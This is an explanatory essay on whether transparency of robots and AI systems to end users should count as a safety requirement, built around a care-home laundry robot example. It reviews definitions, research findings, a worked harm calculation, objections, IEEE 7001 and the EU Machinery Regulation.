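# Transparency of AI and Robot Behaviour to End Users as a Safety Requirement

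## What it means for a robot or AI system to be transparent to its users

A robot or AI system is transparent to its users to the degree that they can tell what it is doing, why, what it will do next and what it cannot do. Transparency is the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines. A survey cited in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) found it in 73 of 84 sets. Many roboticists, standards bodies and lawmakers also treat it as a safety requirement, arguing that people cannot stay safe around a machine they do not understand.

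Suppose a wheeled robot carrying laundry stops halfway down a care home corridor while a resident with a walking frame is coming the other way. There is room to pass, though not much, and she has to decide whether to walk past. The robot may have stopped to give way after sensing her. It may be waiting for the lift or about to turn into the room beside her, or it may have lost its position on its map. She can't tell which by looking at it, and in some of these cases she should not walk past.

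### The terms

An explanation is a message, in words or pictures, that gives reasons for what a system does. For example, a robot gives a resident an explanation when its screen reads "Waiting for the lift". Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that answers the question "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if the user fell.

An explanation can also be wrong. Suppose the robot has stopped because it lost its position, but the screen shows "Waiting for the lift", the usual reason for a stop. The message is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it does not report what actually caused the behaviour. This is a current concern with robots that use large language models to talk. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that such explanations can convince people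 without reflecting the system's internal reasoning.

Legibility and predictability began as properties of movement. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) calls a motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A robot that rolls straight down the corridor towards the laundry room is predictable to anyone who knows its destination. But if two doors stand close together, the straight paths to them look much alike for most of the way. A legible path swings out early towards the correct door, which makes it somewhat less efficient and therefore slightly less predictable.

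Dragan and colleagues turn both ideas into mathematics. Observers expect an efficient robot, so the predictable path is the one with the lowest cost *C*, which for arm movements they take as half the squared velocity added up over the whole motion. For legibility they model what an observer infers partway through, when the robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

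Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal *G* beforehand, and V_G is the cost of the lowest-cost route to *G* from a given point. The fraction equals 1 if the path so far is what an efficient robot would take to *G*, and it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every unit of cost the path would waste. Suppose the resident thinks the linen room and the lift are equally likely, and the robot drifts left, which wastes nothing on the way to the linen room and one unit on the way to the lift. She should now give the linen room a probability of about 73%. The legible path keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible throughout, with extra weight on the beginning.

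The model applies only while the robot is moving. Once the laundry robot stops, its path gives the resident no new evidence, so she must rely on whatever other signals it provides.

Unlike the properties above, a mental model belongs to the user. It is her working idea of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. A resident who has met the robot fifty times may have concluded that it always waits for her to pass. This belief may predict the robot's behaviour correctly for months and still be false, for instance if the robot waits only when its sensors have detected her. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) trace uninterpretable behaviour to such mismatches between the machine and the observer's model of its goals, information or capabilities.

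### Conflicting definitions

Researchers do not agree on this vocabulary. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) points out that in computing generally, a "transparent" process runs without the user being aware of it, which is close to the opposite of what a safety rule requires. Within robotics, *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) found that some authors equate transparency with predictability, some with users' understanding of a robot's abilities and intent, and others with giving explanations. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) reserves "transparency" for what a robot is doing and "explainability" for why. The review *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) lists definitions of transparency, expressivity and predictability that match other authors' definitions of explainability.

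The meaning of "legibility" also varies. Chakraborti and colleagues treat it as equivalent to transparency, while *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) extends it to any message from a robot that an observer can interpret correctly. "Predictable" has at least two technical meanings. For Chakraborti and colleagues, a plan is predictable when the observer can tell how it will continue, even if the plan itself is unexpected. A robot that starts reversing down the whole length of a corridor could be predictable in this sense and still baffle the observer. Dragan and colleagues use "predictable" to mean something closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call "explicable", which is that the behaviour is close to what the observer expects.

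A study that reports a benefit from "transparency" may have tested a light signal, a spoken explanation or a change in how a robot's arm moves. A result for one of these is weak evidence that another would have the same effect.

Transparency here means that users understand what the system is doing, why, what it will do next, and what its limits are. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018) describes the first three together as one of the most common readings of the term. The definition also includes limits because Hellström and Bensch, in *Understandable robots* (2018), argue that understanding a robot includes its capabilities and limitations as well as its intentions. Including them seems right for safety. If the laundry robot's sensors tend to miss the thin legs of a walking frame, that is probably the most important thing for this resident to know about it. Legibility here refers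 only to a property of movement, and predictability means that a person can correctly anticipate what the system will do next.

Users may not draw these distinctions themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote 64 questionnaire statements covering legibility, explainability, predictability and "meta-understanding", a general picture of how the robot works. They showed 322 people picture stories about a robot heading for its charging station. The answers fell into three clusters, not the expected four, because the statements on legibility and meta-understanding formed a single cluster about whether the robot was baffling. Making the robot more predictable also raised people's ratings of its explanations. A second experiment, with 901 people who watched videos in English, German or Italian, supported the three-part structure, though the German version fitted less well.

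The resulting 26-item scale gives researchers a common measure of how transparent a robot seems to its users, which can differ from how well they understand it. The resident with the false rule about waiting might still give the laundry robot the highest score. A high score also does not mean that a user trusts the robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues separate transparency from trust because a person can understand a machine well and conclude that it is unreliable.

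### Who needs to know what

The resident is an end user, someone who uses a system or is served by it but did not build it. When the robot carries someone else's laundry past her door, she is also a bystander, someone near a system they have not chosen to use. Felzmann and colleagues list others with a stake in a typical healthcare robot: the managers who bought it, the staff who work with it, the relatives who decide whether a family member should engage with it, the developer, and the companies that supply its infrastructure.

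Suppose the robot starts up again while the resident is alongside and knocks her down. The engineer fixing the fault wants sensor readings and code. An accident investigator wants a record of the events leading up to the collision and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. Winfield and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Before the robot entered the building, a safety certifier should have seen evidence of how the manufacturer tested it and, if the system learns, details of its training data. Lawyers use all of this information and may also ask about the manufacturer's quality management. None of it would have helped the resident, who had a few seconds to find out whether the robot was about to move. A system can therefore be transparent to its engineers without being transparent to its users, or the reverse.

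The organisation that deploys a system may have its own reasons for making it transparent. Felzmann and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Weller, include two such reasons in their scheme: to make users comfortable enough to keep using the system, and to lead them to take some action. For example, a shop may explain a recommendation so that the customer will click and buy. An explanation can achieve either aim without improving anyone's understanding.

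End users also differ in their capacity to understand a system. Assistive robots often serve people with dementia or children with autism, and Felzmann and colleagues note that methods that work for other users may not work for these groups.

### Knowing that it is a machine

Some transparency rules require only that people know they are dealing with a machine. The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's *Principles of Robotics* state that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that its design does not exploit vulnerable users. Winfield and colleagues describe a similar starting point in the draft of IEEE 7001, a technical standard on transparency, under which bystanders should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction.

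Disclosing that a system is a machine gives users useful information when the system is a chatbot or a voice on the telephone. It adds almost nothing for the laundry robot, since the resident can already see that it is a robot and still cannot tell whether to walk past. This kind of disclosure guards against deception about what a system is, but it does not explain what the system is doing. Evidence that people recognise a machine as a machine should therefore not count as evidence that they understand it.

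People readily attribute thoughts and intentions to robots, and Mazzola and colleagues note that this can lead them to overestimate what a robot can do. A resident might know that a robot is a machine and still assume it has noticed her because its "face" points towards her.

### What is in use, and who uses it

Homes have by far the most robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mostly mass-market household machines, up 37% in a year. It counted almost 250,000 professional service robots, so suppliers sold well over a hundred consumer robots for each professional one. These counts cover a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. The federation also strongly discourages comparing different editions of its report.

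Most workplace robots are still industrial machines that repeat a single task. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number in use at around 5 million. The industrial machines that matter most here are cobots, which share a workspace with people without a fence, but neither source counts them separately. Among professional service robots, transport and logistics machines sold the most, with 117,500 sold in 2025. Hospitality robots came next, many of them guiding or informing people in public places, followed by floor cleaners. Hospitality robots and floor cleaners spend much of their time among bystanders.

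Sales of surgical robots rose 57% in 2025 to 8,400, and hospitals bought a good share of them. *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern* (2025), an earlier release from the federation, put 2024 sales of all medical robots, including rehabilitation and laboratory robots, at about 16,700. No count of robots includes diagnostic software. This software has no movements to observe, so a clinician who wants to know why it flagged a scan depends entirely on what it displays. Figures are thinnest for schools, because the federation's list of leading applications has no entry for them.

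Humanoids are few but growing in number. The federation counts about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but apparently use a broader definition, so the two sources' figures cannot be combined to show a trend. According to the federation, most current humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a human to operate the machine remotely. This complicates transparency in a way the older definitions hardly anticipate, because a robot may have acted as it did because a remote operator made it do so.

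Larger groups of users generally get less training. Surgeons and line workers usually get some before they use a robot, whereas the buyer of a robot vacuum gets a manual, and the patient on the operating table and the visitor in the hotel lobby get nothing. Participants in research projects can also lack guidance. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) describes a study that placed a storytelling robot called Jibo with families for an extended period. Some parents did not know what it could understand or how to interact with it, especially at first, and some commented that they had been given no introduction.

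### From information to harm

Advocates of transparency claim that people get more out of a system they understand. The preprint of *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that communicates its cleaning schedule, so that people can plan around it or change it. Advocates also claim that transparency reduces unintended side effects, such as the hesitation and needless interventions that follow when a robot's behaviour is unclear, and that it improves safety, meaning fewer injuries and wrong treatments.

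All of these depend on four steps. The system gives out information, the user forms a more accurate mental model, she acts differently as a result, and this reduces harm. Each step can succeed while the next one fails.

Displaying information does not ensure that users understand it or change what they do. In the corridor, the robot's screen may display "Waiting for the lift" in letters too small for the resident to read, or it may show so many messages that she has stopped looking. She may also understand that the robot is about to turn and walk past anyway, because she is tired and her chair is on the other side.

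Transparency could also do harm by changing how users act. Reliance means acting on what a system does or advises, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong. A spoken "Please go ahead" might lead the resident to step past a robot that she would otherwise have left alone. This saves her a minute if the robot has detected her correctly, but puts her in its way if it has not. Angelopoulos and colleagues and Mazzola and colleagues both list misplaced trust among the dangers, and more communication from a robot does not automatically reduce it.

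How much harm results from a person's behaviour around a robot also depends on the robot. A light robot that moves at walking pace may do little injury however badly a resident misjudges it, so understanding it better would prevent few injuries. Understanding a heavier or faster robot can prevent more harm, but only when the robot behaves as people have learned to expect. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. A resident who understands what the robot is meant to do will predict the other 9,900 movements, but may be less prepared for the mistakes.

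## The argument that users need to understand a robot to be safe with it

The case for transparency as a safety requirement starts from how people think and ends with what designers owe them. Several authors have each defended parts of it, and together their claims form this argument:

1. People form a mental model of any robot they deal with, whether or not its designers help them.
2. Without help, their model is often wrong.
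3. People with a wrong model misuse the robot, avoid using it or collide with it.
4. The robot can give them the information that their model lacks.
5. Designers should therefore have to build robots that give it.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, argue that people who interact with complex machines inevitably build mental models of them. People make sense of one another's behaviour by attributing it to beliefs and goals, and they do the same with nature and objects. If this is right, a resident will invent her own theory about the laundry robot when its designer doesn't provide an explanation.

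Her theory may well be wrong. Wortham and colleagues point out that the human ability to understand others developed among people and animals, and a robot need not work as they do. A nurse who slows down as the resident approaches has almost certainly seen her, whereas the robot may have slowed down for a bump in the floor. Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, add that non-specialists struggle to work out a robot's reasoning by watching it, and that even its designers find it increasingly hard to trace faults this way.

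A wrong model of the robot can lead to misuse, or relying on the robot for something it can't do. The resident might lean on the laundry robot to steady herself, for instance. It can also lead to disuse, as when someone unplugs a robot that would have called for help after a fall. Both can begin at the first encounter. According to *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2022), people with no experience of a robot base their trust on their attitude to technology and on the reputation of the companies and institutions behind it. They may therefore trust the robot far too much or far too little, regardless of how well it performs.

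The claim about collisions comes from Hellström and Bensch. Shikhar Kumar's 2021 doctoral proposal, which Bensch co-advised and which is also titled *Understandable Robots*, cites them for the view that a robot is more likely to collide with a bystander if it cannot explain what it is doing.

Wortham and colleagues hold designers responsible for making robots understandable to users. They start from the EPSRC principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and they think this duty matters most where users are vulnerable, as in care homes and hospitals, or where a misunderstanding could be dangerous.

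Some people support transparency to users for reasons other than the users' safety. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, goes further than most in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), proposing that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. But he argues for telling users because it builds their trust. Trust makes users safer only if the robot deserves it. Winfield connects safety with certifiers, who need to check the system's processes against standards.

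In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues argue for explainable robots on grounds of physical safety, because collisions may become more likely now that fences no longer separate robots from workers. But the safety benefit they describe comes mostly after an incident, when an investigator queries the robot's records to find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat. Such investigations could make the robot safer for everyone without any user understanding it better.

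The conclusion follows from the first four claims only if users also act more safely once they have the information, and if transparency is worth the effort, which designers could instead put into better sensors or brakes. Wortham and Theodorou describe the relationship between transparency, trust and usefulness as complex, particularly outside industry.

### Hellström and Bensch's model

Hellström and Bensch, in *Understandable robots*, give the most formal account of how a robot could supply the missing information. They use "state of mind" for everything about an agent that might matter to someone interacting with it, including its knowledge, capabilities, goals and progress on a task. For the laundry robot, this would include its planned route and whether it has detected the resident. One agent understands another to the extent that it knows enough about the other's state of mind to interact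 with it successfully. A communicative action is anything an agent does that is intended to increase another agent's knowledge of the first agent's state of mind, such as saying a sentence, flashing a light or projecting an arrow onto the floor.

The model uses four symbols. *M_R* is the robot's state of mind and *m_R* is the human's model of it. *M_H* is the human's state of mind and *m_H* is the robot's model of that. The human's understanding of the robot then depends on the mismatch

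|M_R − m_R|

which is zero when she understands it completely and grows as her model gets worse. The expression is not ordinary subtraction, and designers have to decide for each application what counts as a mismatch and how large it must be before the robot does something about it.

The robot cannot observe *m_R* directly, so it has to estimate what the resident believes about it. This estimate forms part of *m_H*. According to the abstract of *Understandable robots*, the robot's communicative actions therefore aim to reduce the mismatch between its own state and what it infers she believes. If it infers wrongly, it may stay silent while she is badly mistaken.

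Hellström and Bensch illustrate the process with an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian. The car's software has decided, given the traffic, not to slow down. When the pedestrian steps towards the road, the car infers that he expects it to slow down. It detects a mismatch between his belief and its plan, and selects a communicative action to reduce it, in this case honking and flashing its headlights. The pedestrian concludes that the car will not slow down and that he should not cross. He sees no serious misunderstanding left, so he has no need to signal back.

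To do this, the car needs what Hellström and Bensch call a second-order theory of mind, which represents what the pedestrian believes about the car. A first-order theory of mind would only let it estimate whether he was going to cross. A car with neither might assume that every pedestrian will cross.

Simpler robots can use the model too. One example is a robotic forklift that projects light patterns onto a warehouse floor to show people where it is going. In the simplest version, the designers assume that nobody knows the forklift's plans, so it projects its planned path all the time. In the more selective version, the forklift estimates where each person is heading by extending their current movement. It signals only when it predicts a collision, by marking the point where the collision would happen.

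The model does not specify whom the robot should address, or whether it should speak first or wait for someone to ask. Whom it addresses matters in a care home corridor, where a message to a nurse might lead a resident to think the robot has also noticed her.

Kumar's proposal notes that Hellström and Bensch offered a theoretical framework but no user studies. Later work has begun to address how the robot could estimate what a person believes. *Enhancing Robot Understandability* (Kumar, Edan and Bensch, 2026) examines how people's behaviour indicates that their state of mind differs from the robot's.

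Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, objects to the assumption behind models of this kind that a robot becomes understandable by revealing the hidden states that caused its behaviour. Drawing on research into conversation, Jung argues that people settle what a gesture means by how they respond to it, so it has no fixed meaning for an observer to decode. Many British drivers, for example, flash their headlights to let someone cross. The pedestrian in Hellström and Bensch's example could therefore take the signal as an invitation, and the car would detect the misunderstanding only when he stepped into the road. Jung wants designers to concentrate on robots that keep adjusting to people and can repair a misunderstanding as it develops.

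Hellström and Bensch anticipate some of this. They criticise older theories of communication for treating the receiver as passive, and their robot can revise its estimate of the human's beliefs based on what she does next. Jung does not reject such estimates altogether. The larger safety problem is that interaction may never reveal what the robot cannot do. Each time the resident passes the laundry robot safely, she becomes surer that it always detects her. Unless someone tells her that its sensors tend to miss walking frames, she could find this out only by being hit.

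### When an explanation lowers harm

Whether an explanation makes people safer depends on which of the robot's actions they stop as a result. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the laundry robot takes 1,000 actions, of which 2% are wrong. It might set off while someone is in its way, for example. A resident or member of staff sees each action coming and can press a button to stop it. Harm arises when they fail to stop a wrong action, and also when they stop a right one, since this delays the laundry and leaves the robot blocking the corridor. The expected harm is

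H = N × [p × (1 − c) × W + (1 − p) × s × S]

where *N* is the number of actions and *p* the share that are wrong. Users catch a share *c* of the wrong actions, and each one they miss costs *W*. They needlessly stop a share *s* of the right actions, at a cost of *S* each. Let a needless stop cost 1 unit and a missed wrong action cost 50.

Suppose users who get no explanation catch 8 of the 20 wrong actions and needlessly stop 49 of the 980 right ones. The 12 wrong actions they miss cause 600 units of loss and the needless stops cause 49, for a total of 649.

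Suppose the robot explains each action in a way that helps users notice errors. They catch 14 wrong actions and still stop 49 right ones, so the total falls to 349. If the explanation only reassures them, they stop fewer actions of both kinds, say 4 wrong and 10 right. The total then rises to 810, which is worse than with no explanation.

| | Wrong actions caught (of 20) | Right actions stopped (of 980) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Expected harm |
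|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 49 | 939 | 649 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 14 | 49 | 945 | 349 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 4 | 10 | 974 | 810 |

Of the three explanations, the reassuring one does the most harm, even though it produces the most correct decisions. Right actions greatly outnumber wrong ones, so users can make more correct decisions by allowing nearly every action. A researcher who counted correct decisions, or asked users how confident they felt, could easily conclude that the reassuring explanation was the best.

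Reassurance can still reduce total harm. Here it avoids 39 needless stops but lets through 4 more wrong actions, which is a net benefit if a missed wrong action does less harm than 9.75 needless stops. This might be true of a robot whose worst mistake is delivering towels to the wrong room.

An explanation is more likely to expose errors if it contains something the user can check. Suppose the robot is about to set off because it has failed to detect the resident in front of it. The messages "Going to the linen room" and "No one detected ahead" could both be faithful, but only the second gives her a reason to press the button, because she knows she is there and can tell at once that something is wrong.

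The calculation assumes that users have time to act. In a narrow corridor, the robot might reach the resident within a second of her reading the message, in which case even a message that exposes the error would prevent little harm.

### Objections and replies

Safety engineers have long objected to relying on users at all. ISO 12100, the general international standard for the safe design of machinery, requires designers to reduce risk in a set order. They should first design hazards out, for instance by making a robot lighter or slower. They should then protect people from the remaining hazards with devices such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine when someone comes close. Information for users comes last, whether it is a manual, a warning sign or a signal from the machine, and designers may not substitute it for the earlier steps. One reason for this order is that people may not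 follow the information.

In the figures above, the earlier steps can reduce harm as much as the explanation that exposes errors. If engineers halved the robot's error rate to 1% and gave users no explanation, the expected harm would fall from 649 to about 350. If they instead halved the damage from each wrong action, perhaps with padding and a lower speed, it would fall to 349. The explanation helps only people who notice it, understand it and press the button in time, while padding also protects a resident who is looking the other way. Similarly, a safety engineer would probably ask why the car in Hellström and Bensch's example honks at the pedestrian when it could brake.

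Defenders of transparency can reply that designers never remove every hazard. A cobot that moves slowly and stops on contact may still be holding a sharp part. Wortham and colleagues treat the user's mental model of a robot as separate from engineers' verification that it behaves safely, so working on one does not replace working on the other. A fence cannot protect patients from mistakes made by diagnostic software. The doctor who reviews its output is often their main protection, so her understanding of the software matters more.

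This reply seems right, but it shows only that users' understanding can reduce the risk that remains after good engineering. Advocates often draw the stronger conclusion that a machine is safe because its users understand it.

Some people cannot use explanations at all. Wortham and colleagues consider transparency particularly important in care homes and hospitals because people there may be vulnerable, but many of the people there cannot follow or remember a message. Papagni and Koeszegi offer a partial answer. They want robots to treat every first-time user as a novice and to begin by stating their role, purpose, abilities and limits. They argue that an explanation simple enough for someone with no knowledge of robots should also work for people who know more.

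Simpler explanations would reach more people, but not everyone. A resident with dementia may forget the introduction to the robot before it comes back, and a carer who remembers it will not always be with her. The care home therefore needs a robot that is acceptably safe around people who understand nothing about it. The home can treat any benefit from explanations as extra protection for people who do understand them.

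Another objection is that explanations are only approximate, which Papagni and Koeszegi (2020) list among the field's main problems in *Understandable and trustworthy explainable robots*. In later work they conclude that perfect explanations do not exist. They propose judging an explanation by its plausibility, which the robot and the user work out together in a particular situation. If the user does not find the first attempt plausible, the robot can try again.

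Plausibility is a poor test for catching errors. The laundry robot's false "Waiting for the lift" message is plausible, so the resident has no reason to ask for another. The test may be reasonable when a library robot recommends a novel, one of their examples.

Wortham and colleagues suggest a better defence of approximation when they say that a model of another agent need not be accurate as long as it predicts behaviour. A resident can safely believe that the robot "wants" to reach the linen room if this belief leads her to stand in the right place. But for safety, the model must also predict what happens when the robot fails. An explanation could leave out most of the robot's inner workings if it is accurate about the few facts that affect the risk of injury, such as whether the robot has detected anyone. Even this accuracy may be hard to guarantee. Kunze and colleagues want a language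 model to use a robot's logged data to answer questions, and they list the faithfulness of its answers as an unsolved problem.

People also have limited attention. In the example, an explanation that exposes errors reduces expected harm by 300 units over 1,000 messages, or 0.3 units per message. If a needless stop wastes a minute, the benefit disappears once each message takes 18 seconds to read, and few take that long. It is a greater problem if users stop reading. If they read only a third of the messages and gain a third of the benefit, they catch 10 wrong actions instead of 14, and the expected harm goes back up to 549.

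The usual reply is that robots should communicate less. *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, including Hellström and Bensch, 2020) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Papagni and Koeszegi likewise note that explanations can become unnecessary or even damaging once a robot has proved reliable.

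Even with these proposals, a robot that communicates less can fail to warn people it has not detected. The forklift that signals only when it predicts a collision would project nothing if its sensors missed a worker, so he would get no warning when he most needed one. A forklift that always projects its path would still show him where it was going, although the projection would take up more of everyone's attention, and people might stop looking at the floor over time. For collision warnings, an unobtrusive signal that is always on may be safer than one that the robot gives only when it predicts a collision.

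Transparency might also shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. If the robot displays "No one detected ahead" and then hits the resident, the manufacturer could say that she had a warning and should have pressed the button.

Research on blame offers some indirect evidence on this argument. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) tested whether a robot's autonomy and transparency affect how people assign credit and blame. Participants blamed a more autonomous robot more, and themselves and other participants less. When the robot explained its behaviour, they blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot less.

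Later findings on autonomy are mixed. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes one study in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible, contrary to Kim and Hinds's result. It also describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as the human involved when they believed the robot was autonomous. NC State University's account of the Furlough experiment describes a stronger effect, with participants usually blaming the robot when they believed it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. The university adds that employers could find it harder to hold staff accountable if people blame the robot.

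None of these findings shows that explanations shift blame from a manufacturer to an injured user, because the comparisons are mainly between the robot and the people working with it and usually leave out the manufacturer. The findings do suggest that people judge responsibility by how a robot appears to them as well as by what it did, and a manufacturer has considerable control over how its robot appears.

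Advocates can reply that transparency also helps to hold makers to account. Winfield wants every autonomous system to carry a data recorder and argues that public trust requires accountability as well as transparency. A record that the robot failed to detect the resident would help her case against the manufacturer. It would help less if a court or insurer accepted that a message on a screen had shifted the duty of care to her. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring explanations while leaving the maker's other duties unchanged. ISO 12100 similarly bars designers from substituting information for safe design.

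### Which premises depend on evidence

Most of the argument consists of factual claims that could turn out to be false. Researchers can find out whether people form wrong models of a robot by asking them what it is doing and comparing their answers with its program. They can test whether the robot's explanations improve those models by giving the explanations to only some people. To show that wrong models cause injuries, they would need evidence from accidents, or at least from situations in which people could have been hurt.

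Researchers should separately test the unstated claim that people who understand a robot better act more safely around it. In the test, the robot should sometimes be wrong, and people should have a chance to stop it. The results should include both how many wrong actions people stopped and how many right ones. Without both counts, researchers could not tell whether an explanation helps people notice errors or just reassures them.

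Hellström and Bensch's definition of understanding complicates such tests. In a description of a talk on the subject, Bensch says that humans understand robots "in the sense of being able to successfully interact with them". If understanding includes successful interaction, it is partly true by definition that people who understand a robot interact with it more successfully. To test the claim, researchers have to measure what people know about the robot separately from how well they interact with it.

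Researchers also need to measure users' knowledge directly. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, distinguish the accuracy of people's mental models of a robot from how well people say they understand it. They expect that the two may differ, and they followed users of a robot outside the laboratory from week to week to find out.

The final step, that designers should have to build transparent robots, also depends on judgements that experiments cannot settle. In the calculation above, one missed wrong action counted as much as 50 needless stops. A care home manager who deals with the delays might choose a lower figure than a resident whom the robot could knock down.

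## Laws and standards that make transparency to users a safety requirement

Transparency became part of British robot policy through the EPSRC's *Principles of Robotics*, which came out of a workshop in 2010. Winfield and colleagues call the principles the first national-level policy on AI. The fourth principle is that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, but it has no legal force.

The transparency rule in the EPSRC Principles of Robotics is aimed more at preventing exploitation than injury. Its commentary discusses robot pets, which may comfort people who cannot look after an animal. Once an owner is attached to the robot, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires and charge her for meeting them. This is a good reason to tell her that the robot is a machine. The Principles offer no experiments, and such a modest requirement hardly needs them, but a duty to explain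 what a robot is about to do needs a separate justification.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 requires much more. The IEEE, an international engineering association, wrote it so that assessors could check a system's transparency. The standard is voluntary, so manufacturers have to follow it only if a contract or regulation requires it. It applies to all autonomous systems, from robot toys to diagnostic software.

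Winfield and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, describe a draft of it. The draft defines transparent information as honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. The laundry robot's false "Waiting for the lift" message would therefore not count as transparent.

The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The users' scale for robots is abbreviated below.

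| Level | What users must have | What it would mean for the laundry robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The resident has to guess |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Staff can look up why it might stop in a corridor |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Staff can watch a simulated stop |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The resident can ask why it stopped |
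| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | She can ask what it would do if she walked past |
| 5 | Not defined | |

Level 4 comes closest to what the resident needs, because she has to decide what to do next. But every level depends on someone looking for the information, so a resident who does not know she can ask will learn nothing. The user levels are also not cumulative, so a manufacturer may provide the simulation without the manual.

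A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a robot with an accident recorder but no manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want assessors to report its level for each group.

As a worked example, they assess RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a Wi-Fi connection, cameras for eyes, a chatbot, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment had found that people might trip over the bear and that its batteries might overheat. It had also found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for her, and that she and her parents might trust it too much.

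RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. Its manual covers the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust and how parents can minimise them, and there is an online visual guide for parents and children. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the EU standard for electric toys and documents on how the maker validated it. It reaches level 2 for investigators because it logs its sensor inputs, commands and movements, which it does only because the risk assessment recommended a log. It also reaches level 2 for lawyers, because they can see that risk assessment.

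Much of the child's protection therefore depends on a parent reading the manual. The bear has no function for explaining why it just did something, even though it already has a chatbot.

Winfield and colleagues also specify a fictional cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, similar to the laundry robot. They require a manual and an interactive guide, but not levels 3 and 4, because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. That reason is weaker than it seems, because a single behaviour can have several causes. The laundry robot, for example, might stop for at least four different reasons. They also require physical cues that show where the sensors are, which might help a resident more. She would be less likely to assume that the robot had noticed her just because its "face" pointed towards her.

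In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art. A robot with a language model can now answer both questions fluently, though its answers may not be faithful. An assessor checks whether a feature is present but does not have to test whether it helps users understand the robot or act more safely.

Both worked examples are invented, so they are not evidence that the levels protect anyone. Winfield and colleagues argue for the standard on the grounds that autonomous systems go wrong, users need to understand them, and accountability is impossible without transparency. They also admit that transparency may lead to over-confidence, and cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model.

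### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to a legal requirement that robots explain their actions. It binds manufacturers who sell machinery in the EU and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III covers machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such machinery to give operators understandable information about "its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)".

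The word "why" makes this duty unusually demanding for a safety law, but the duty is only one of several ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. Others concern working postures and room to move. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, also describes the change as an extension of the ergonomics requirements. The duty may also help prevent collisions, but the section does not give that as its purpose.

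The manufacturer also owes this duty only to operators. In EU machinery law, an operator is someone who installs, runs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, while anyone in the danger zone is an "exposed person". A nurse who sends the laundry robot on its round is an operator, but a resident who meets it in the corridor is only an exposed person, so this section does not require the manufacturer to explain the robot's planned actions to her.

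It is unclear how many robots count as self-evolving. A robot that keeps learning in a care home surely does, but the many robots on sale whose software learned in the factory and no longer changes are harder to classify. The Regulation also excludes most household appliances intended for domestic use, which other product-safety laws cover. This exclusion probably applies to robot vacuums, which belong to by far the largest group of robots in use.

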